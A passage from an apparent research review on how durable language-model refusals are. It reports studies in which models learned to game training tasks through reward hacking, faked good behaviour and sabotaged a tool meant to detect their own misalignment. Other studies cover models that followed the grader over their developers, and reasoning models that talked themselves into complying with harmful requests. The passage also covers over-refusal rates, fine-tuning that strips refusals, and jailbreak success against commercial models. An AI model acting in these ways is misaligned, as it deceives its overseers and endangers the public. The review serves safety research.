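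The claim about context holds for some factual errors, since Paris is not the capital of Germany, whoever asks. It holds less well for harm, which can depend on the user's intent, as OpenAI acknowledges in its newer policy on illicit behaviour. Cheng lists revealing private information as a clear violation, but repeating a user's own address to them is different from giving it to a stranger. Cheng also treats whether a response contains instructions for making weapons as a yes-or-no question, but the answer is not obvious when the response contains only some of the steps.

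The list would also probably never be complete. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes harm prevention as a "whack-a-mole approach" in which developers deal with concerns one at a time, sometimes after the harm has happened. New tools and uses can add to the list faster than developers can finish it.

Cheng is right that adding rules can only shrink the set of permitted responses, but the remaining responses may not be good. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a type of request 50% of the time, refuses needlessly 40% of the time and gives a safe, useful answer 10% of the time. If developers eliminate the harmful answers and the others keep their proportions, 80% of the responses will be needless refusals. A rule against needless refusals would help, but applying it takes the kind of judgement about context that Cheng says makes preferences hard to learn. Also, a rule removes responses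 outright, whereas penalising one harmful response in training can make others more likely.

As evidence, Cheng cites the success of training on mistakes alone, including the mathematics experiments by Zhu and colleagues, whose models already knew many of the right answers. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, arguing that its principles mainly describe what a model should not do. But the method also has the model revise its answers, which gives it better ones to learn from. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite later work on Constitutional AI in which one broad principle, "do what's best for humanity", partly generalised beyond a list of specific bad traits. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that specific prohibitions are the natural thing to teach.

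The paper's recommendation is more moderate than its title suggests. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone need positive training, and would use prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. Teaching a model to respond well to harmful requests often requires both, since a good response has to leave out dangerous details and still offer the user something useful.

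### When other aims outweigh a rule

Turner's concern that other aims will defeat a prohibition has a simple mathematical counterpart. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. One kind of agent gives each a fixed weight. If the weighted value of the task is T and that of the rule is C, the agent breaks the rule with probability

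1 / (1 + e^(C − T)).

When C is 4, the agent breaks the rule about 12% of the time for a task worth 2 and about 98% of the time for a task worth 8. A valuable enough task will outweigh any fixed penalty for breaking the rule, or any fixed reward for following it, because only the difference between the task's value T and the penalty or reward C matters.

Another kind of agent learns from experience. It starts out equally likely to follow or break the rule. After n occasions on which following the rule paid off and k on which breaking it did, it breaks the rule with probability

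(1 + k) / (2 + n + k).

After 100 occasions that favour the rule, the agent's probability of breaking it is about 1%. If developers then move the agent to an environment that rewards only task completion, the probability takes another 100 occasions to reach 50%, but the agent will probably have broken the rule at least once within the first 12. With 1,000 occasions of earlier training, the probability takes another 1,000 to reach 50%, and the first violation will probably come within 37. Ten times as much training therefore delays the first violation only about threefold. An agent with a short memory, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, reaches 50% within seven occasions, however long its earlier training lasted.

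Brennan and colleagues compare these agents with one that has a built-in prohibition, which makes the action unavailable. Later experience cannot weaken the prohibition, but it also cannot correct it. In their model, a population of agents dies out if all of them take an action that the environment does not reward. If the forbidden action is the right one 5% of the time, a population with the prohibition survives only 20 encounters on average.

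A penalty in training does not create a prohibition of this kind, because the action still has some probability. Software that blocks a dangerous tool call comes closer. The model's agents only count outcomes, so its numbers don't predict how long a language model's refusals will last. The model does show that how long a prohibition lasts can depend on whether later training can change it, a question that neither Turner nor Cheng addresses directly.

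### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether RL on good conduct in some situations would improve a model's conduct in others. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and planning for what could go wrong. A language model then wrote conversations that tested each trait in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, and changing them means updating the robots' firmware while most are working. In a good answer, the model looks for a way to avoid the update, or else limits it to a few robots and prepares to reverse it.

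The researchers replaced 5% of a normal RL data mixture with these conversations and rewarded the model according to criteria written for each conversation. A baseline model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the normal mixture. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the model trained with the replacement data scored 0.607 on average, and the baseline scored 0.406.

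The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, health advice, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well) and other conduct. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model also improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points. This suggests that the improvement was not only due to the model recognising tests, which sometimes makes models behave better. Its scores in science and software engineering also rose.

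Two further models were trained to test how far the effect spread. One had no health or science conversations in its special 5%, but still improved on health evaluations. The other had only health conversations, but did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its improvement on a test of general misalignment was too small to rule out chance.

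To test whether the conversations were responsible for the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the original reward improved significantly on seven. The behaviour being rewarded therefore mattered more than the subjects of the conversations.

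This supports part of Turner's recommendation, since training on broad good conduct carried over to new situations. It does not show that rewards work better than penalties, because the scoring criteria listed failures to avoid as well as things to do. For example, the criteria for a conversation about an untraceable medical study included withdrawing the claim and not inventing citations. RL with a baseline also penalises below-average responses. Researchers could test the two kinds of criteria separately by training one copy of the model only on the things to do and another only on the failures to avoid.

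### Refusals in the trained model

Most of the 53 evaluations measure conduct rather than refusals, but OpenAI also counted how often the models refused. Across the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The largest increase was on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on the model, where refusals rose from 7% to 40%.

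To check whether refusals explained the improvement, the researchers compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured the trained traits. Across the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and there was almost no difference on the tests of scheming (0.002) and deceptive reasoning (−0.003). Extra refusals may explain much of the improvement on those two tests. These refusals may be appropriate, because declining to take part in a deception can be the right response. The rise in everyday refusals is harder to justify. Ordinary conversations also probably contain few of the safe but alarming requests that best reveal over-refusal.

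### How well the good conduct lasted

The researchers next instructed each model to adopt a persona. One persona gave misleading medical guidance, another gave mental-health responses that OpenAI does not allow, and a third gave careful medical help. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better. Some of the trained model's scores are approximate.

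| Persona | Baseline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental-health | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical | 0.483 | 0.548 |

Under the harmful medical persona, the baseline lost 64% of its score and the trained model lost 26%. The helpful persona improved both models by almost the same amount, so the trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. This is the study's best evidence of persistence, because the two models had the same amount of RL. But the instructions were much simpler than purpose-built attacks, and the evaluations mainly measured the quality of advice. It is unknown whether the same training would protect refusals of requests such as those for weapons information.

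The last test was further training on bad medical advice. The researchers compared the trained model with a model that had not yet undergone RL. The table shows how much each score fell. Higher scores again mean better conduct, including on the misalignment test.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
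| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model trained on beneficial traits learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, at least as measured by HealthBench, but the damage spread much less to its other conduct. If refusals behave the same way, training on beneficial traits might stop harmless or narrowly harmful fine-tuning from weakening refusals in general, but it would do less to protect a particular refusal from fine-tuning that directly targets it.

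Even the protection against wider damage may not come from the beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that RL in general might make a model's conduct harder to change, and comparing against a model with no RL cannot rule this out. They could have separated the two explanations by giving the same bad medical advice to the baseline from their other experiments, which had ordinary RL.

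## Whether refusals carry over to agent tasks and survive later training

Developers often teach refusals with chat prompts, but people then use the models as agents or train them further for other work. In one experiment, safety training with chat prompts improved a model's behaviour in chat, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks. In other experiments, harmless training in mathematics or programming removed most of a model's refusals. Developers can prevent much of this loss, but only while they control the later training.

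### Good conduct in chat, misconduct in agent tasks

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on its training tasks. Mowshowitz quotes and discusses their findings in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its prompts or by fine-tuning it on invented documents, then trained it with RL on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks. When it learned to cheat on these tasks, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake good behaviour and sabotage work. When the researchers asked it to help with the study's code, it wrote a deliberately poor tool for detecting its own misalignment.

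The researchers then gave the model safety training with ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks and sabotage research. More varied safety training was effective, and so was making sure cheating did not work in the first place. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help.

This was a harder test than asking whether refusals carry over from chat to agent tasks, because RL had already rewarded misconduct in programming tasks. The chat training had to overcome an existing habit in a setting it didn't cover. It might have carried over better in a model that had never learned to cheat. Mowshowitz doubts that varied safety training is a lasting solution, because it may fix behavior only on the kinds of task it includes.

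Another remedy, inoculation prompting, kept the reward unchanged but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result by Betley and colleagues. A model they fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming, but the code had little of this effect when they presented it as educational.

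The wider effect of a reward therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets the rewarded action, which the basic update formula does not include. If a grader mistakenly rewards a few harmful answers, and the model recognises them as something its developers forbid, the effect could go beyond weakening the average penalty. However, Mowshowitz reports that when cheating worked only about half the time, the wider effect was about half as large. This is roughly what we would expect from averaging the rewards, and it does not suggest that inconsistent rewards have a more lasting effect.

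### Less misalignment in later experiments

Two later teams found the cheating easier to reproduce than the wider misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the ones that cheated gave misaligned responses only about 2–15% of the time on average. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model failed 71% of the time. In two of the four models, fine-tuning on the invented documents had raised misalignment before RL began.

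Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and let two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discover the cheats. Both came to cheat often, and some of the cheating carried over to new kinds of task. But their scores stayed near zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

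Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov also added a strict instruction never to cheat, while continuing to reward cheating. The models cheated less for a short time, then went back to it, and never mentioned the instruction. This small experiment shows that a prohibition can fail when later RL rewards the forbidden action. However, the models already cheated often, so RL had far more instances of the forbidden action to reward than it would in a model that nearly always refuses.

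It is unclear why these models did not become more widely misaligned, since both did after SFT on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the invented documents may have taught Anthropic's model to associate cheating with a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too focused on software. The starting models may also matter. Yudelson and Ivanov used finished models, whose earlier safety training may have offered some protection, whereas Anthropic used a pretrained one.

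Neither team repeated the chat safety training, so the contrast between chat and agent tasks still rests mainly on Anthropic's experiment. The contrast fits the earlier finding that a third of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal, as well as Anthropic's later experience with its own models. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, the company says its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests that include a faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution, where the right response is to stop. Anthropic hypothesizes, with some supporting evidence, that updated RL and safety training environments have improved its later models.

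### Refusing because of the grader

A model could also behave differently as an agent because it expects a different grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. When the leadership prefers honesty, a model that follows its developers' wishes should keep the promise, and one that follows the grader should break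 it.

The researchers applied this test to two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in an RL run that trained its abilities but included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version | Grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 78 |

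The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar trend appeared across 14 sets of programming tests, where the researchers gave the grader and the developers opposing preferences about trivial matters such as quotation marks. After learning to cheat in training, an open model shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

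The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to this change. The two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of responses to tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, so a developer who only counted these mentions would have seen little difference.

A model with a learned aversion to helping with an attack would behave differently from one that refuses only because it expects a grader to penalise the help.

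| What the model expects | Model with an aversion | Model that follows the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The grader penalises harmful answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| The grader checks only whether the task is finished | Refuses | Helps |
| There is no grader | Refuses | Hard to predict |

A model that avoids harm for its own sake and a model that only follows the grader earn the same reward in training, because the grader penalises harmful answers. More of the same training would not separate them. Neither would replacing a reward for refusing with a penalty for helping, since the model that follows the grader would do well under either. Training might only teach that model more precisely when graders penalise harm. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this from earlier work, in which safety training carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The two models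 are likely to behave differently on agent tasks, because training for those tasks often rewards passing a program's tests.

These experiments tested promises and programming style rather than refusals, and used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so they can't show how much a released model's refusals depend on an imagined grader. A researcher could adapt their method to measure this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether graders penalise a kind of harmful answer, then comparing how often each refuses.

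### Models that talk themselves into complying

Later training on harmless data can weaken refusals almost immediately. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instructions sharply reduced refusals within five updates.

In reasoning models, the loss can take an odd form. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason about mathematics, science or code, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, s1.1, Phi-4 and Nemotron. Before this training, fewer than 5% of 313 undisguised harmful requests succeeded. Afterwards, 60–95% did. (The judge's threshold was 2 on a scale of harm from 1 to 5, so these figures include fairly mild harm.)

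In 20–60% of the successful harmful requests, the model's reasoning included an excuse for complying that the user had not given. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1 reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Other models' reasoning treated a request as fictional or hypothetical. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They did not find phrases typical of it in s1.1's 1,000 training examples.

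The models could still recognise harmful requests, but they complied more readily. When asked directly, they classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe, and in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases they stated in their reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach paused s1.1 at each excuse and made it write a different sentence. The excuses had shifted the model's internal activity towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacement sentences had almost no effect. Strengthening the activity linked to harmfulness after an excuse restored many of the refusals.

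Self-jailbreaking appeared after SFT, after RL and after a combination of the two. RL on mathematics can make a model more compliant in general without rewarding any harmful answers, so it is only partly reassuring that RL can't reward harmful answers a model never gives.

A small amount of safety training prevented most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 on its original 1,000 examples plus 50 that reasoned about safety policies. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned just as well. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, but it refused anyway. Like training a model to recover from a harmful opening, this made the final answers safer without removing all the excuses from the reasoning.

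### A pull back towards pretraining

One explanation for such losses is that later training lets a model slip back towards what it learned in pretraining, from far more text than any safety dataset contains. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In the comparison, pretraining is the stiff spring and safety training the weak one:

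F ∝ |D| × ΔD_KL.

Here |D| is the size of a dataset, and ΔD_KL is how much further the model's outputs have moved from that data. Since F is the same for both datasets, the model's fit to the smaller one worsens more. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times the size of the safety data, a little further training should worsen the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

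Ji and colleagues tested two consequences, the first being that returning a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning should be easier than moving it to a later one. They saved three copies of each model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' responses and earlier copies on later copies' responses. Moving back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

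The second prediction was that models with more safety training should lose their safety faster. The researchers trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Versions trained on more safe responses started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. Safety also fell more steeply at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

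Part of this would happen without any pull towards pretraining. Imitation training corrects the model most on tokens it finds unlikely, so it has a stronger effect on an unsafe answer that safety training has made rare than on one that was already fairly likely. That could explain why the safest copies lost safety fastest, but not why they ended up the least safe. The theory also assumes that the model learns from all the data together. Real training happens in sequence, and Ji and colleagues did not test the whole sequence from pretraining onwards.

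How well refusals survive later training depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, fine-tuned the same safety-trained Llama model separately on 5,000 mathematics problems and on 5,000 sentences from film reviews. Harmful requests succeeded 66.0% of the time after the mathematics and 6.2% after the reviews. The amounts of pretraining, safety training and new data were the same, so the difference must come from what the model learned or how the examples looked.

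Other evidence suggests that models do not fully return to their original state. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reversed a model's fine-tuning until its behaviour scored the same as before. The model still gave the original fine-tuning data a higher probability than the untouched model did, and it relearned the behaviour faster. The difference in probability was generally larger after longer training. A refusal that seems to have vanished may therefore be easier to restore than to teach from scratch, just as some animals quickly resumed habits that punishment had suppressed.

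*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's conduct, found no pull back toward pretraining behavior. After substantial harmless further training, its models generally stayed about as misaligned as they were at the end of post-training. The paper measured general misalignment, which may change less under further training than refusals do. Elasticity is a reasonable explanation of why safety training can be fragile, but it doesn't predict which later training will weaken it.

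### Whether the original signal makes refusals last

No study appears to have trained copies of one model to refuse, each with a different method (SFT, preference optimisation or RL), and then given them all the same later training. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether penalties make refusals more durable.

The closest evidence is discouraging for DPO. *When Safety Routing Breaks* mainly examines refusals learned through SFT, but it also includes a Llama 3.1 model that learned them from DPO's contrasting signals. No attacks on this model succeeded at first. After fine-tuning on just 100 everyday instructions, 66.96% succeeded, and using 5,000 instructions raised this only to 67.88%.

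This result is worse than that of Guan and colleagues, who found that most of DPO's advantage survived harmless fine-tuning. Their models had already received their developers' post-training before DPO, while this one started from a base model, so DPO's effect may last longer when it reinforces existing refusals. Differences in the later training could also explain the gap. OpenAI's fine-tuning test can't show which explanation is right, because it compared a model trained with RL to one trained without it.

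Training examples may matter as much as the reward or penalty signal. Teaching a model to recover from harmful openings strongly protected it against prompts that supply them, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning quickly undid this "deep alignment" in Gemma-2-9B. A different defence that reads and acts on safety signals in the model's internal activity still produced refusals more than 99% of the time after 1,000 updates. This is consistent with the finding that self-jailbreaking models can still recognise harm. Fine-tuning seems to weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing more than the recognition itself.

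### Protecting refusals during later training

Several defences leave the original refusals as they are and change the later training instead. Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting and borrow methods from continual learning, which tries to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Their most reliable method, DER, keeps a small store of harmful requests along with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to possible next tokens. The loss during later training is

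loss on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²,

where λ sets the strength of the protection. Another method, LwF, stores no safety examples and instead keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to what it was before. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after training on mathematics, in percent. In the two middle columns, some of the new examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

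| Later training | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 10% harmful | Attack success, 20% harmful | Over-refusal, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 1.3 |
| With DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 14.4 |
| With LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 3.0 |

DER preserved refusals well at both levels of harmful data, but it also refused more safe prompts, and mathematics accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0% in the harmless case. Even with 50 stored examples, it kept attack success to 3.5% when 10% of the data was harmful. LwF refused far fewer safe prompts but failed suddenly when the share of harmful data doubled from 10% to 20%, so a developer who tested it only at 10% would have missed the problem.

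Developers can also leave out the training examples that do the most damage to refusals. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Thong Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly each harmless example would change the model's parameters (the size of its gradient). They then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on a fifth of a set of instructions, chosen in different ways. Attack success rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, 12.7% with a random selection and 5.8% with examples near the middle. In a longer test on a smaller model, choosing the middle examples cut attack success from 16.6% to between 2.7% and 6.0%, depending on how many they kept.

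The examples that pushed models hardest also left them closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity would predict. Many were tasks with very short answers, such as classification, which conflict with the model's tendency to write at length. That is hard to reconcile with Alssum and colleagues' experiment, where classifying film reviews did much less damage than mathematics. The selection method may work even if this explanation is wrong, since it uses only the size of the push.

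*RefusalGuard* penalises changes to the internal activity linked to refusals during later training, and leaves other activity free to change. After two models were trained on ten harmful examples, attacks succeeded 68–75% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and about 1–3% with the penalty. The average harmfulness rating fell less, from 3.78 to 1.85 in one test of Llama, so some responses that counted as refusals may still have contained harmful material. The method also reduced learning, as Gemma scored 60.4% on school mathematics, compared with 70.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

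Some loss of refusals in later training may be unavoidable if refusals and other abilities share parts of the network. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that they do, and found the same overlap in a small model whose safety training used DPO. Penalising harmful answers during that model's safety training did not separate refusals from its other abilities.

Malicious RL needs a different defence because the attacker chooses the reward. One proposed defence, reward neutralisation, tries to make refusals so uniform that the attacker's grader can't rank them, which would leave GRPO without a training signal. This conflicts with the advice to vary the wording of refusals to make them harder to remove. The defence would also do little against SFT, where the attacker supplies the harmful answers directly.

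All the defences that alter later training work only if whoever runs that training uses them. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models on the company's own computers can add stored safety examples, filter the data and test the result before anyone uses it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people who download them can skip these steps and train refusals away with very little data, whichever mix of rewards and penalties produced the refusals.

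## How refusals hold up in released models

The leading commercial models refuse nearly all plain requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026, testers found hundreds of reliable ways past the safeguards of two models and none past those of two others. Much of the difference may come from filters that developers place around a model, so tests of finished products are limited evidence about the effects of training.

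### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. It measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. The index combines versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

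The overall score is a weighted mean of the two rates that favors refusing, but a model can't rank first by refusing everything. Models that behave very differently can still get the same score. Suppose, for illustration, that the score were an arithmetic average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, and so would a model that refused 75% of harmful requests and answered half of the harmless ones. Anyone choosing between them would need to see both rates.

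The index currently covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use. Few people would dispute how a model should respond to requests involving them, so the results are easier to interpret. But the index leaves out subjects where the right response depends heavily on context, and requests with unclear intent are where safe-completions improved on refusal training.

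Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. This matches what a determined user could do with each. However, only the commercial models' scores include the effect of safety filters, so a commercial model could score higher without having been trained any better.

A model's score also depends on how the test counts blocked prompts. On its own FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero but does not count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal, so a service that blocked every prompt would get a perfect score on both measures. Artificial Analysis uses an adapted version of the test, which may treat blocks differently.

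### Plain requests and the filters in front of the model

The clearest figures on filters come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers tested four commercial models on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that stated no purpose, and half made the harmful purpose obvious. The researchers sent each request ten times without disguise, and counted it as a failure if any of the ten replies gave substantial help.

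Claude Fable 5 helped with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15. All 17 failures were on technical requests that stated no purpose. The researchers also asked each model to classify the requests. Grok rated 359 as harmful (counting any classification that it refused or that a filter blocked as a harmful rating), so it probably recognised the harm in most of the requests it helped with. Self-jailbreaking models also helped with requests they recognised as harmful.

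Many requests never reached the model. The table shows the percentage of plain requests that each company's service blocked before the model wrote anything, averaged over the two kinds of request.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 90 | 11 | 8 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
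| Grok 4.5 | 39 | 82 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's filters blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5, so the model's perfect result doesn't show whether it would have refused on its own. Gemini's result is more informative because, outside biology, Google's service let almost every request through to the model, which helped with only one of 288. Unless another safeguard blocked its answers later, Gemini's training had made it refuse plain requests very reliably.

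The study did not include harmless requests, so its figures don't show how often a filter blocks them. A filter that blocks every harmful chemistry question might also block many legitimate ones.

### The same models under attack

Timm and colleagues then combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester built another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of the five subjects. Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the tester's attacks, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal attacks against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

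Testing a model with undisguised requests can reveal little about how well its refusals hold up. Gemini refused nearly all such requests, but almost half of the expert's attacks reliably got past its safeguards. The researchers estimate that somebody trying random attacks would spend about $278 on average to find a universal one for Gemini, and $58 for Grok.

Finding no universal attacks in 1,000 random tries is good evidence that they are rare, but some may still exist. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could be up to about 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 universal attacks could remain undiscovered. The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified, which would tend to make every model look safer. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can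 be particularly effective against the most robust models.

Filters may explain part of the pattern. Biology is the only subject in which all four companies blocked most plain requests, and the only one in which none of the four models had a universal jailbreak. But GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted attacks in subjects where its filters blocked few plain requests, such as chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, where they blocked only about 7%. The model's own refusals may be strong in these subjects, its filters may react more to an attack's disguise than to a plain request, or a second filter may check the answer. Testing the model with its filters off would show which explanation is right.

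A model can have no universal jailbreak and still give dangerous help in a particular conversation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that all four chatbots refused at first, but the testers then obtained information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks. Brinsa argues that the safeguards rely on signals that the attacker writes. OpenAI's o3 had the same weakness with its two pyrotechnics prompts. Four tests are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an initial refusal may not last through a conversation.

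### What has changed since 2025

Outside tests from 2025 were less encouraging. In July, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reported average safety scores from 52.4% for the worst model to 86.2% for the best. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, so a model that refuses well in one area may do badly in another.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given soon after work on GPT-5, Davies described two years of testing safeguards with most of the leading developers. Davies's team had got past the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, although dedicated engineering had made this much harder. The team looked for universal jailbreaks that would support a long harmful process, which is harder than getting a single bad answer.

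By July 2026, FAR.AI's testers could not find a universal jailbreak for the newest Claude and GPT models, or for the versions before them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that, for some developers, the gap between how well refusals hold against plain requests and against adversarial ones has narrowed, at least for widely known attacks. Davies's team had much more time and could adapt its attacks, so it might still have succeeded against these models.

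The number of universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance in biology fell from ten in Grok 4.3 to zero in Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four subjects, the newer model had at least as many as the older one.

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests. It gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using attacks that take one or several turns:

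| Model | Chemical weapons (%) | Biological weapons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, so they can't show how much Gemini improved between versions. They are low for a single attempt, but a persistent user still has a high chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give about a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

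Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 shows why that calculation can mislead. Participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke through. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, about 94% of people who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, although participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average. Many may have sent only a few messages or attacked only the hardest models, but differences in skill probably mattered too. Those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times each, which is consistent with people reusing a method once they find one that works.

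### Why developers add filters and monitoring

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes defence in depth, which uses several safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. It combines training the model to behave well, containing it in sandboxes, blocking dangerous uses, and monitoring. Timm and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with separate checks on the request, the model's reasoning and internal activity, and the answer.

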